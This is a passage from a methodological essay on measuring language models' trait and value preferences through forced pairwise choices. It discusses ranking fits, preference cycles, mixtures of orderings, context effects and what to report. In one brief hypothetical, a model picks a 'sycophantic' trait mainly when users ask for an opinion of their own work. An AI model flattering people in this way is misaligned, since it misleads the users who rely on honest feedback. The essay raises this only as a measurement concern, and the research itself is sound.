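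In practice the model won't follow each ranking perfectly. If it picks the higher-ranked trait 80% of the time in every context, the pooled rates fall from 67% to 60%. Telling 60% from an even split takes about 194 choices per pair, compared with 68 for 67%. Within a single context, 20 choices per pair are usually enough to tell 80% from an even split, so testing three pairs in three contexts would take about 180 choices.

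A researcher can test this explanation by sorting the messages into kinds before looking at the results and fitting a separate ranking to each. If context is the cause, the choices will be consistent within each kind, and changing the mix of kinds will weaken or remove the cycle. The kinds have to match the distinctions that affect the language model's choices. Sorting messages by length, for example, could leave coding, distress and fiction mixed in every group.

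### Several orderings within one context

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model may have several rankings and switch between them from one response to the next, even when the prompt stays the same. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and later training combines feedback from many people who may judge the same answers differently.

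**The mixture model.** Their model gives each ordering k a weight wk, its own set of scores, and a probability αk of choosing at random. If sik is the score of trait i in ordering k, on the natural-log scale, the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = sum over k of wk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + e^(sjk − sik))]

For each choice, the model first draws an ordering according to the weights. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αk and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule for that ordering. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because language models often refuse difficult choices and may state that they are picking at random.

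In trait data, the random-choice term α would also reflect the judge's errors. A judge that names the wrong trait 10% of the time has the same effect on the win probabilities as a language model that chooses at random 20% of the time. The researcher can't distinguish the two from the fit alone, and would need a separate estimate of the judge's error rate to interpret α.

**Counting the orderings.** Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings:

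effective number = exp(−sum of wk × ln wk)

The result is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings share it equally. Unequal weights give something in between. When they fitted human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the three orderings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. Their estimates for the language models were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
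|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

The number of orderings varies between tasks for the same language model. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Gemma 3 12B has about two for moral dilemmas and one for jokes.

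A model's choices can contain several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. City populations are matters of fact, yet when DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks 50 US cities by population, it places Denver third in two orderings and forty-first in the ordering with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Something similar could happen with traits if a model reads an unusual word such as "satisficing" in two ways.

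The fit allows no more than five orderings, so the effective number can't exceed 5. Estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 mean that all five carry nearly equal weight. The prior favours a small number of orderings, so the high estimates must come from the data. But because the fit uses all five orderings it allows, it can't show whether five is the right number. The true number could be higher, or the choices might not come from a mixture at all.

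Chawla and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial choices with a known number of orderings. They report that it works well for up to four orderings and less well for five, although they list tests with only one, two, three and five. In an example with five orderings, the estimated scores still correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, and most of the error was in the orderings with little weight. The procedure also worked less well when there were many similar orderings or when most choices were random.

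The 95% intervals are narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas. But they are calculated by assuming that the choices come from a mixture of at most five orderings, and they don't include uncertainty about that assumption. Raising the limit to ten would be a useful check. The published check used only choices simulated from the mixture model itself, so it would also be useful to simulate choices from a different process, such as one ranking with a shift for each pair, and see how many orderings the fit gives.

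Better predictions for pairs left out of the fit are stronger evidence than the estimated number of orderings. The mixture's advantage on these pairs was small or absent for jokes and populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the fits for those tasks are close to a single ordering. That is true of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 35B, but five of the seven models have more than one estimated ordering for jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has nearly five for populations. So in some cases the fit seems to find extra orderings that don't improve prediction much.

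In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ordering, or very nearly one, but the choices still violated strong transitivity. The typical excess violation in these nine is about 0.028, compared with 0.034 in the other cases for which Chawla and colleagues list a figure. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has an effective number of orderings of exactly 1.00, yet its violation is one of the larger ones, at 0.077. A single Bradley-Terry ordering always satisfies strong transitivity, even with random choices added, so something else must explain these violations.

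A clear cycle needs at least three orderings, because two can produce only a weak one. If the model follows each of two orderings without error, the one with more weight decides every majority, so there is no cycle. With Bradley-Terry noise, two orderings can form a cycle, but by a rough calculation its weakest majority can't exceed about 55%.

**Separating hidden orderings from context.** A researcher can distinguish hidden orderings from context by giving the language model the same message and the same two traits many times. In the example with coding, distress and fiction, the answer never changes for a given message. If the model instead switches between three equally common orderings, two answers to the same message will agree only 5/9 of the time (56%). Disagreement could also be ordinary noise, so the researcher needs to check that the cycle still appears when the message stays the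 same.

Even then, win rates may not show which orderings are present. An equal mixture of one ranking and its reverse gives a 50% win rate for every pair, as does tossing a coin. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. The explanation would be much more convincing if choices made for similar reasons formed a consistent ranking and different reasons went with different rankings.

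### Different attributes for different pairs

A single rule can also produce a cycle within a single context. The psychologist Amos Tversky described how this happens in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using gambles like the ones that Song and colleagues later gave to language models. One set runs from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step, the chance rises by 1 in 24 and the prize falls by 25 cents.

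In Tversky's account, a person comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in the chance of winning and take the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in chance is too large to ignore, so the same person takes the safer one. With the gambles ordered from largest prize to smallest, each gamble then beats the next, but the last beats the first.

Traits could work the same way. Suppose that a language model cares about how informative and how kind an answer is. "Blunt" answers are the most informative and the least kind, "gentle" answers are the reverse, and "precise" ones are in between. The model picks the more informative trait unless the other is much kinder:

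- "blunt" beats "precise", because the difference in kindness is small;
- "precise" beats "gentle", for the same reason; and
- "gentle" beats "blunt", because the difference in kindness is large.

If the model applies this rule without error, each trait beats the next every time. The win rates in such a cycle can all be well above the 2/3 limit for mixtures, and the cycle can appear in the answers to a single message.

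The rule also predicts which new traits will form cycles. The researcher can ask people to rate traits for kindness and informativeness, then predict which pairs will reverse before collecting the choices. A trait slightly kinder than "blunt" should still lose to it, but a much kinder one should win. A mixture of orderings gives no reason to expect a reversal at a particular difference in kindness.

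There is little evidence that language models choose this way. Song and colleagues took three of their five sets of gambles from Tversky's experiments. Those three sets produced only five of the 11 violations found across 360 Bayes factors, and a violation need not follow Tversky's pattern. Language models may have less reason than people to overlook a small difference, because they receive the chances as exact figures such as 29.17% and 33.33%. A difference in kindness between two traits is much vaguer, so the results for gambles don't rule out this explanation for trait choices.

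The moral dilemmas are closer to traits in this respect. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle for GPT-OSS 20B involving a male athlete, a male executive and an old woman. The two men differ mainly in occupation, while the old woman also differs from them in age and sex. The model could be using different attributes for different pairs. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as a possible explanation but test only the mixture.

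### Correlated noise between similar traits

The versions of Thurstone's model discussed so far assume that each trait's appeal varies independently, but the appeal of similar traits may vary together. A message that makes "systematic" more appealing will probably do the same for "methodical".

When the appeal of two traits varies together, the shared variation cancels out in a comparison, so even a small difference in average appeal can decide most of the choices. Suppose that "systematic", "methodical" and "playful" have average appeals of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The appeals of the first two have a correlation of 0.98, and that of "playful" varies independently. "Systematic" then beats "methodical" 69% of the time, and "methodical" beats "playful" 53% of the time. "Systematic" beats "playful" only 56% of the time, but strong transitivity requires at least 69%.

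If the noise follows a normal distribution, correlation can explain many violations of strong transitivity, including some of those found by Chawla and colleagues. Like unequal variances, though, it can't produce a cycle by itself, so it can't explain a confirmed one. With other kinds of noise, correlation is less clearly distinct from a mixture of orderings. In the example with coding, distress and fiction, the appeal of all three traits changes together from message to message, which produces a cycle.

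The data collected by Chawla and colleagues can't separate correlated noise from several orderings. A crossed design helps in a trait-choice test because it tests every pair of traits on the same messages. If "systematic" and "methodical" share noise, they will tend to beat "playful" on the same messages, and one of them should beat the other more often than their similar scores would suggest. The second pattern may be hard to detect, because a judge that can't distinguish systematic answers from methodical ones will push the recorded result towards an even split.

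### The dispute over what cycles mean

Researchers disagree about whether inconsistent choices are errors around one preference, signs of several preferences, or evidence that the model has no settled preference.

Mazeika and colleagues treat a language model's choices as noisy evidence of one underlying utility for each outcome. They compared 18 open and five proprietary models on 500 outcomes, usually sampling each prompt ten times. To measure inconsistency, they drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that the preferences formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones.

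The researchers also have other evidence for a single utility. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences more accurately, and the researchers could estimate them from the models' internal activations. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, phrasing or labels of the options.

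Mazeika and colleagues also argue that some apparent inconsistency is really indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whether that was the money or the car. It consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Always picking A may therefore indicate that the model rates the two options about equally.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in tests where models had to carry out the task they chose. The tests covered 20 models from ten providers and used choices such as which of two questions to answer.

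Stronger preferences reduce cycles even when a ranking fits the choices no better, so a falling cycle rate isn't enough to show that the fit has improved. In the earlier example, a model chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and single choices formed a cycle 22% of the time. If both rates rise to 90%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will be chosen over C 98.8% of the time. At those rates, only 2% of single choices form a cycle. One ranking fits perfectly in both cases, and the cycle rate falls only because the model chooses more consistently within each pair.

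Position bias could also contribute to the trend in the study by Wang and colleagues. They showed each model 900 pairs of questions, with positions drawn at random, and found large position biases in several models. If each pair appeared only once, a model that always picked the first option would have a cycle rate of 25%, the same as coin tosses. Wang and colleagues correct for position when they measure the strength of preferences, but the cycle rate has to come from the choices themselves because fitted scores can't form cycles. If less capable models are also more biased towards one position, part of the trend doesn't reflect their preferences among the questions.

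A low cycle rate doesn't rule out several orderings either. If 60% of the choices in every pair follow one ordering, that ordering decides every majority, and the pooled preferences contain no cycles even though the other 40% of choices follow something else. The increase in decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues report is harder to reconcile with several orderings. If a model picks the same option 95% of the time in nearly every pair, few of its choices can follow a second ordering that disagrees with the first.

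Chawla and colleagues' explanation, that a model has several preferences, is the better one where its choices are divided but follow a pattern. The violations of strong transitivity remained after they controlled for prompt and order, and some of the orderings make sense. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering for moral dilemmas favors protecting children and pregnant women, and correlates at 0.68 with the most common human ordering. But the orderings found for Gemma 3 12B have no clear moral interpretation.

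They say only that the models behave as if several orderings produced their choices. The phrase "parliament of thoughts" suggests more, but they don't claim to have found a mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if the same orderings and weights reappeared in a new set of choices, or if changing an internal activation moved all the choices from one ordering to another. The best evidence for the view of Mazeika and colleagues would be that violations of strong transitivity disappear once a statistical model includes unequal variances and correlated noise.

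A language model may also construct an answer each time without having preferred either option beforehand. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) supports this reading by testing a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. It compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint meant that the lives were equally valuable, with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. The paper concludes that a model's answers depend largely on the method used to obtain them.

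This applies closely to the trait-choice test, because its prompt also leaves out any neutral option. A researcher could add "neither in particular" as a third choice. If the language model usually chose it, the forced choices would be weak evidence of its character. However, the judge would have to recognise such answers, and an answer written in no particular manner could still look precise or calm.

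Having no settled preference differs from being indifferent. An indifferent model should choose about evenly however the question is worded, and a small improvement to one option should make the model choose it consistently. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car follow that pattern. If a model has no settled preference, rewording the question without changing its meaning should shift the model's choices by more than sampling error, and cycles found with one wording should often disappear or change direction with another.

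*Incoherent Values?* (2026) pairs each of several graded versions of one statement with a fixed alternative, and has the model choose with and without written reasoning. If the grades run from worse to better, a model with a settled preference should switch between the statement and the alternative at most once, apart from noise. Traits are harder to test this way because more of a trait isn't always better, as it is with money. A model may prefer a slightly playful answer to both a serious one and a very playful one.

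Each of the three explanations could be right for different models or questions. For trait choices, varied context is the most natural one to consider first, because the test draws its messages from a wide range of real requests. The forced-choice studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Chawla and colleagues didn't vary user messages in this way, so their results can't show how much of the inconsistency in trait choices comes from context.

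| Cause | Sign in the data | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Majorities reverse when the traits swap places | Repeat each pair equally often in both orders |
| Judge confusing two traits | One-sided errors in particular pairs | Have people or another judge label the same answers |
| Context | Consistent choices within each kind of message; pooled cycles average at most 2/3 | Sort the messages in advance, then change the mix |
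| Several orderings in one context | Cycles within single messages, averaging at most 2/3 | Repeat the same message and check whether reasons or activations separate the choices into consistent rankings |
| Different attributes for different pairs | Cycles within single messages that can exceed 2/3 | Rate new traits on the attributes and predict which pairs will reverse |
| Correlated noise | Lopsided results between similar traits; no cycles if the noise is normal | Use the same messages for every pair and check whether similar traits win on the same ones |
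| No settled preference | Cycles that change or disappear with the wording | Reword the prompt and add a neutral option |

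## When a single ranking hides divided preferences

A researcher can fit a ranking to any set of trait choices, even if the choices don't follow a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large scores always has exactly one solution. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted order matches the order of average win rates, even when the choices depend on what they call hidden context. This is anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data used for the fit, such as the topic of a message.

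A language model with no preferences, choosing at random, would still produce a ranking. With 142 choices per trait, its top trait would typically score about 77 points above the average and its bottom trait about 77 points below. The existence of a ranked list is therefore no evidence that a model's preferences are coherent.

### Two opposite orderings

A good fit isn't enough either. Suppose that half of the messages are work requests and half are casual chat. The model ranks "precise" above "warm" and "warm" above "playful" for work, and reverses the order for chat:

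| Pair | Work requests | Casual chat | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| precise over warm | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| warm over playful | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| precise over playful | 84.5% | 15.5% | 50% |

All three traits score 1,000. There is no cycle, because no trait has a majority over another. The equal scores fit the pooled table perfectly and would correctly predict any held-out pair, so they would pass the earlier tests of fit. A model that made every choice at random would produce the same table.

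Having slightly more of one kind of message hardly makes the division easier to see. If work requests make up 55% of the messages, "precise" beats "playful" 53% of the time overall, a lead of 24 Elo points, compared with 294 points within work requests alone. The profile suggests a faint preference for precision, although the model has strong, opposite preferences in the two settings.

Two models can also have the same win rates when their preferences are divided in different ways, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show with an example in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. In a version of that example with traits, one model might favour both "poetic" and "playful" half the time and avoid both the other half. Another might favour "poetic" and avoid "playful" half the time, and do the reverse the other half. If all the other traits are equally strong, every pair is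 50-50 for both models.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. With at least five items, the win probabilities of a mixture of two Bradley-Terry orderings almost always determine both orderings. But the proof assumes exact probabilities, and with real data, a mixture close to an exceptional case is nearly as hard to recover as the exceptional case itself.

The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues has the same limitation, because its likelihood depends only on how many times each item beat each of the others. Even when it finds only one ordering, the preference may not be settled. Three of the language models they tested had a single ordering for the half-lives of isotopes, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may produce one uninformative ranking.

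### Telling a divided model from an indifferent one

The researcher needs information that the pooled table leaves out, and the simplest way to get it is to split the choices by topic. In the example, about 24 choices between "precise" and "warm" for each kind of message would usually show that the preference reverses.

Repeating the same message with the same two traits avoids having to guess which kinds of message matter. The chance that two answers get the same verdict is

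p² + (1 − p)² + 2V

where p is the overall win rate and V is the variance of the win rate from message to message. An indifferent model has p = 0.5 and V = 0, so its two answers agree half the time. For "precise" and "playful" in the example, V is 0.119 and the answers agree 74% of the time. About 32 messages with two answers each are usually enough to detect that difference. For "precise" and "warm" the agreement is only 58%, and the test needs about 300 messages, so it is better to repeat pairs that probably differ strongly between contexts.

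The prompts for the two answers should list the traits in opposite orders. Otherwise, a model that always picks Choice 1 would seem perfectly consistent. The user's message can also make the two answers agree, since almost any answer to a request for a joke may look playful. The earlier check of the judge with assigned traits would reveal this.

Repeating the question doesn't help if the model switches at random between opposite orderings while the message stays the same. Its answers then agree only half the time, as they would if it chose by coin toss. The researcher needs several choices made under the same ordering. Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier methods for separating mixtures rely on such groups, such as comparisons known to come from the same user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) similarly notes that a human rater's identity persists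 across several ratings, and that a method loses this connection if it averages over hidden context separately for each item.

In a trait-choice test, one prompt could offer two pairs at once, such as "precise" or "playful" and "structured" or "poetic". If the model usually picks the two businesslike traits together or the two creative ones together, its choices are linked. This link is weaker evidence of divided preferences than it seems, because the model might choose at random from the first pair and then pick whichever trait in the second pair is easiest to combine with that choice.

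Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to look for hidden context without repeats. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each item. One version uses a mean and a variance, like Thurstone's model with separate variances. They then calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within items)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. The measure was tested on human comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined.

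For trait choices, a low r² is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that preferences are divided, because the method also counts random error as hidden context. The method also fails when choices split 50-50, because equal means then fit the data perfectly whatever the variances are.

### What a middling trait score can mean

The same ambiguity affects single traits. If "playful" wins 55% of its choices against average opponents, its score is 1,035. The model may choose it 55% of the time in every kind of conversation, or it may always choose it in 55% of conversations and never in the rest.

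The difference matters to a developer who has trained the model to be playful. If training raised the trait's win rate from 40% to 55%, its score rose by about 105 points, and a comparison of profiles would count the trait as strengthened. But the 55% could be an average of 95% in casual chat and 15% in work requests. If the developer wanted a playful model everywhere, the training failed for work requests. If they wanted playfulness only in chat, it succeeded, and a rate of 55% everywhere would have been a reason to worry.

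A low average can also hide a failure. If "sycophantic" wins 5% of its choices, it will rank near the bottom. The model may pick it about 5% of the time in all kinds of conversations, or half the time in the tenth of conversations where people ask for an opinion of their own work and never in the rest. The second pattern is more worrying because it occurs where flattery does the most harm.

A ranking weights each context by how common it is, regardless of how much the choice matters there. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary college-admissions assistant. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled ratings therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, although poorer students depend on that information. Similarly, "gentle" could rank low in a trait profile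 if the model chose it mainly for people in distress and they sent few of the messages.

Divided preferences also pull scores towards 1,000. Krishna and colleagues take concentrated scores as a sign of a more neutral identity, but these models could instead be strongly creative for some messages and strongly businesslike for others. Sorting the answers by kind of message would help to show which. Preferences could also vary with the stage of a conversation. Krishna and colleagues tested only single-turn exchanges, and they note that a model's personality may change as a conversation progresses.

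The reverse can happen when training makes a model apply one ordering more widely. Suppose a model chooses "warm" over "blunt" 90% of the time in 60% of conversations, and "blunt" over "warm" 90% of the time in the other 40%. Across all conversations, "warm" leads by 56 Elo points. If training extends the first preference to 90% of conversations, the lead grows to 263 points, even though the preference is no stronger in the conversations that already had it. This is another possible reason for the wider spread of scores that Maiya and colleagues found after character training.

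### Comparing two divided models

A correlation between two pooled profiles can make models look more alike or more different than they are. If one model is businesslike at work and playful in chat, and another is the reverse, an even mix of work and chat messages gives them identical flat profiles, even though they disagree in both settings. Now suppose two models each switch between a businesslike ordering and its opposite, but one follows the businesslike ordering 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Their pooled profiles will be in opposite orders, although both models contain the same two orderings.

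Chawla and colleagues found both patterns in the moral dilemmas when they correlated the models' pooled rankings and their separate orderings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar pooled rankings, but some of their orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar pooled rankings, but some of their orderings were similar. For other pairs, such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, comparing the pooled rankings gave the same result as comparing the separate orderings.

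The evidence for hidden disagreement is stronger than the evidence for hidden agreement. DeepSeek-R1's fit used nearly all the orderings it was allowed, so the separate orderings may not be reliable. Comparing two models also involves up to 25 pairs of orderings. Even if all the pairs were unrelated, the highest correlation across 50 items would typically be about 0.28, so only a much higher correlation would be convincing evidence of a shared ordering.

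A pooled ranking can leave out a lot, as the human answers to the same dilemmas show. The largest of the three orderings, with 59% of the weight, puts protecting children and pregnant women ahead of protecting executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, largely reverses this and favors law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's ordering. These percentages are shares of comparisons, so they don't show that 26% of people hold the second view.

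Gemma 4 31B's only ordering resembles the largest human one, but it correlates at 0.06 with the pooled ranking of the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B. Models from the same developer and family can therefore have different preferences. Chawla and colleagues credit the newer model's size and better alignment, but the two models differ in both age and size, so comparing them can't separate those causes.

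The results show that pooled profiles can mislead, but not how often this happens with traits, because none of the items in the study is a trait.

### When a coherent ranking doesn't guide behaviour

Conversely, a ranking that fits well need not influence what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for this influence in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between outcomes in four areas. Three areas concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies.

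The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of those choices were easy, because saving more members of a group almost always ranked above saving fewer. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which don't involve such quantities.

Zhou and Ackerman then turned the outcomes into rewards:

1. Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident, or a translation from Chinese.
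2. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.
3. The model did each task under two prompts. One offered an outcome from the top third of its own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third.
4. Three judge models compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

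The judges could detect better work, since directly telling the models to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work written for a preferred outcome was no better than work from the neutral prompt, and the effort instruction had improved on that prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in the model's ranking made no clear difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

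This is strong evidence that these preferences didn't act as incentives for writing quality, but it doesn't show that preferences never influence behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and they cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

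A trait ranking is closer to behaviour because each choice comes from an answer the model wrote. But it is untested whether the model shows its top-ranked traits when the prompt doesn't give it traits to choose from. A researcher could send it ordinary messages without the trait instructions, ask the judge which of two traits each answer shows, and compare the results with the ranking's predictions.

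### Choosing what to publish

The researcher should look for differences between contexts before testing the pooled fit, because opposite preferences can cancel out and leave a pooled table that a single ranking fits perfectly. The short-list design described earlier suits this check. It has 20 traits and 68 choices per pair, so splitting the messages into two equal groups gives each trait 646 choices per group. If the choices are independent, a trait's score has to differ by about 58 points between the groups to count as a clear difference, after correcting for the 20 comparisons.

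| What to publish | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| One ranking | The order is similar across contexts, repeated messages show no hidden division, held-out pairs fit, and the intervals separate most traits |
| Tiers | The same conditions hold, but many neighbouring traits have overlapping ranks |
| A ranking for each context | The order differs clearly between kinds of message that the researcher defined in advance |
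| A mixture of orderings | One ranking fails within a single context, a mixture predicts held-out pairs better, and the same orderings and weights reappear in new choices |

If a single ranking fits the choices poorly and no mixture of rankings fits them better, the researcher should publish the win rates and say that no ranking describes them well.

Tiers would represent most existing trait data more accurately than 144 separate places. *Learning when to rank* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that gives items different ranks only when the data contain enough evidence to separate them. The method often produces a simpler summary than a full ranking, particularly when comparisons are scarce. But two traits can share a tier for different reasons. The language model may be indifferent to "patient" but favor "poetic" in some contexts and reject it in others, so tiers don't replace the check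 for differences between contexts.

Whichever form the researcher chooses, readers need the following to judge it:

- **The win table**, with the number of choices for each pair and a separate table for each kind of message. Readers can then refit the scores or change the mix of messages.
- **The error on held-out pairs**, next to the error that sampling noise alone would produce.
- **Intervals for scores and ranks**, with a note of whether the researcher resampled single choices or whole messages.
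- **The number of repeats**, distinguishing new messages from repeated ones. Sixty-eight answers to one message can't show how a preference varies between messages.
- **Any cycle test**, including how the researcher picked the traits and whether the test used new choices. If it found no cycles, readers also need to know how strong a cycle would have to be for the test to detect it.
- **The mix of messages**, because the order of the traits can depend on it.
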